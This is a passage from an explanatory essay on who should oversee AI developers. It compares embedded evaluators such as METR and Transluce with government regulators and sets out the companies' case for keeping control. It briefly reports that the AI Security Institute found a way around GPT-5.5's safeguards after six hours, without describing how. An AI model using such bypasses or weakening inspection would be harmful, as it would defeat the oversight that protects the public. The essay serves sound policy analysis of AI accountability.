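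Competition makes delay riskier for AI developers than for government departments. If the Agriculture Department pauses a programme while its IG investigates, no other department takes its customers. An AI developer that pauses may lose its lead, so its managers have a stronger reason to resist a pause. But competition could also lead some developers to support watchdogs. A company that slows down wants proof that its rivals are doing the same, and Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step towards verifying such commitments. He may be willing to accept an inspector if OpenAI accepts one too.

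Government audits are also too slow for AI development. A US agency has six months just to decide what to do about an inspector general's recommendations, and by then a developer may have replaced the model. An inspector inside a developer would have to spend less time on finished reports and more on watching work in progress, which would bring the office uncomfortably close to helping run that work.

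Financial auditors also have long-established standards for what counts as a fault, which AI evaluators lack. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluations, calls the testing of complex systems "a mess" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Researchers told NPR that good test results often don't show how a system will behave elsewhere. An inspector could still establish whether a company ran the tests it had promised and told the truth about the results, which is a more modest but more realistic job than declaring a model safe.

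Few people can do this work, too. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, sent six people to Anthropic, is looking into that company's security incidents and has agreed to assess OpenAI's training. In such a small field, evaluators are likely to know socially the people they examine, and strict rules about friendships might disqualify many of the best evaluators. Money would help, but Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, questioned in comments to CNBC who is going to pay.

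### Should a regulator do it instead?

A regulator can inspect a company without its consent, return after a harsh report, demand records the company would rather not show, and penalize it for refusing. Bank examiners, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, have legal powers, while METR's staff work at Anthropic under an agreement. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

Britain's experience suggests that a watchdog needs power as well as expertise. The government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a way around them after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the fault, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A regulator with the power to delay the release could have insisted on another test.

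Governments have their own reasons to overlook problems at AI companies, however. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and wants American companies to stay ahead. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't stop him from dismissing the head of a federal AI regulator, so even a regulator with strong powers over the companies could avoid doing anything he disliked. State and European regulators don't answer to him, so a company that had to satisfy several of them would be harder for him to protect. But the company would face conflicting rules, and the regulators would compete for the same few experts.

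A regulator and an internal inspector would be most useful together. The inspector would know which records to ask for, and the regulator could make the company hand them over. The seven-day report in the design above is meant to connect the two, but it would achieve little in a country where no authority has the power or the staff to respond.

### The case for leaving control with the company

Company executives can reply that they are the ones who have to answer if something goes wrong, because they face lawsuits and their customers can leave. They also understand their systems better than any inspector and can shut one down in minutes. If an inspector blocks a security fix by mistake, the public may suffer, and the inspector won't have to pay for the damage.

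Companies can also be generous when access is voluntary. Wijk and his co-authors praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and for giving them more data when they asked. A company that expects an investigator to punish it may provide only what the law requires and have a lawyer in every meeting. Engineers might also be less willing to discuss a problem they only half understand if it could appear in a public report.

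These are good arguments against giving an outsider day-to-day control of a company's research, but weaker ones against letting an outsider inspect the research and report on it, because the executives still make the decisions. Legal responsibility also works badly if a failure could do more harm than the company could pay for, or if nobody outside learns of the failure.

Transluce's work at OpenAI could provide some early evidence of how much access an AI developer will grant voluntarily. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If other evaluators do the same, outsiders could compare companies and see whether access shrinks after an unfavourable report.
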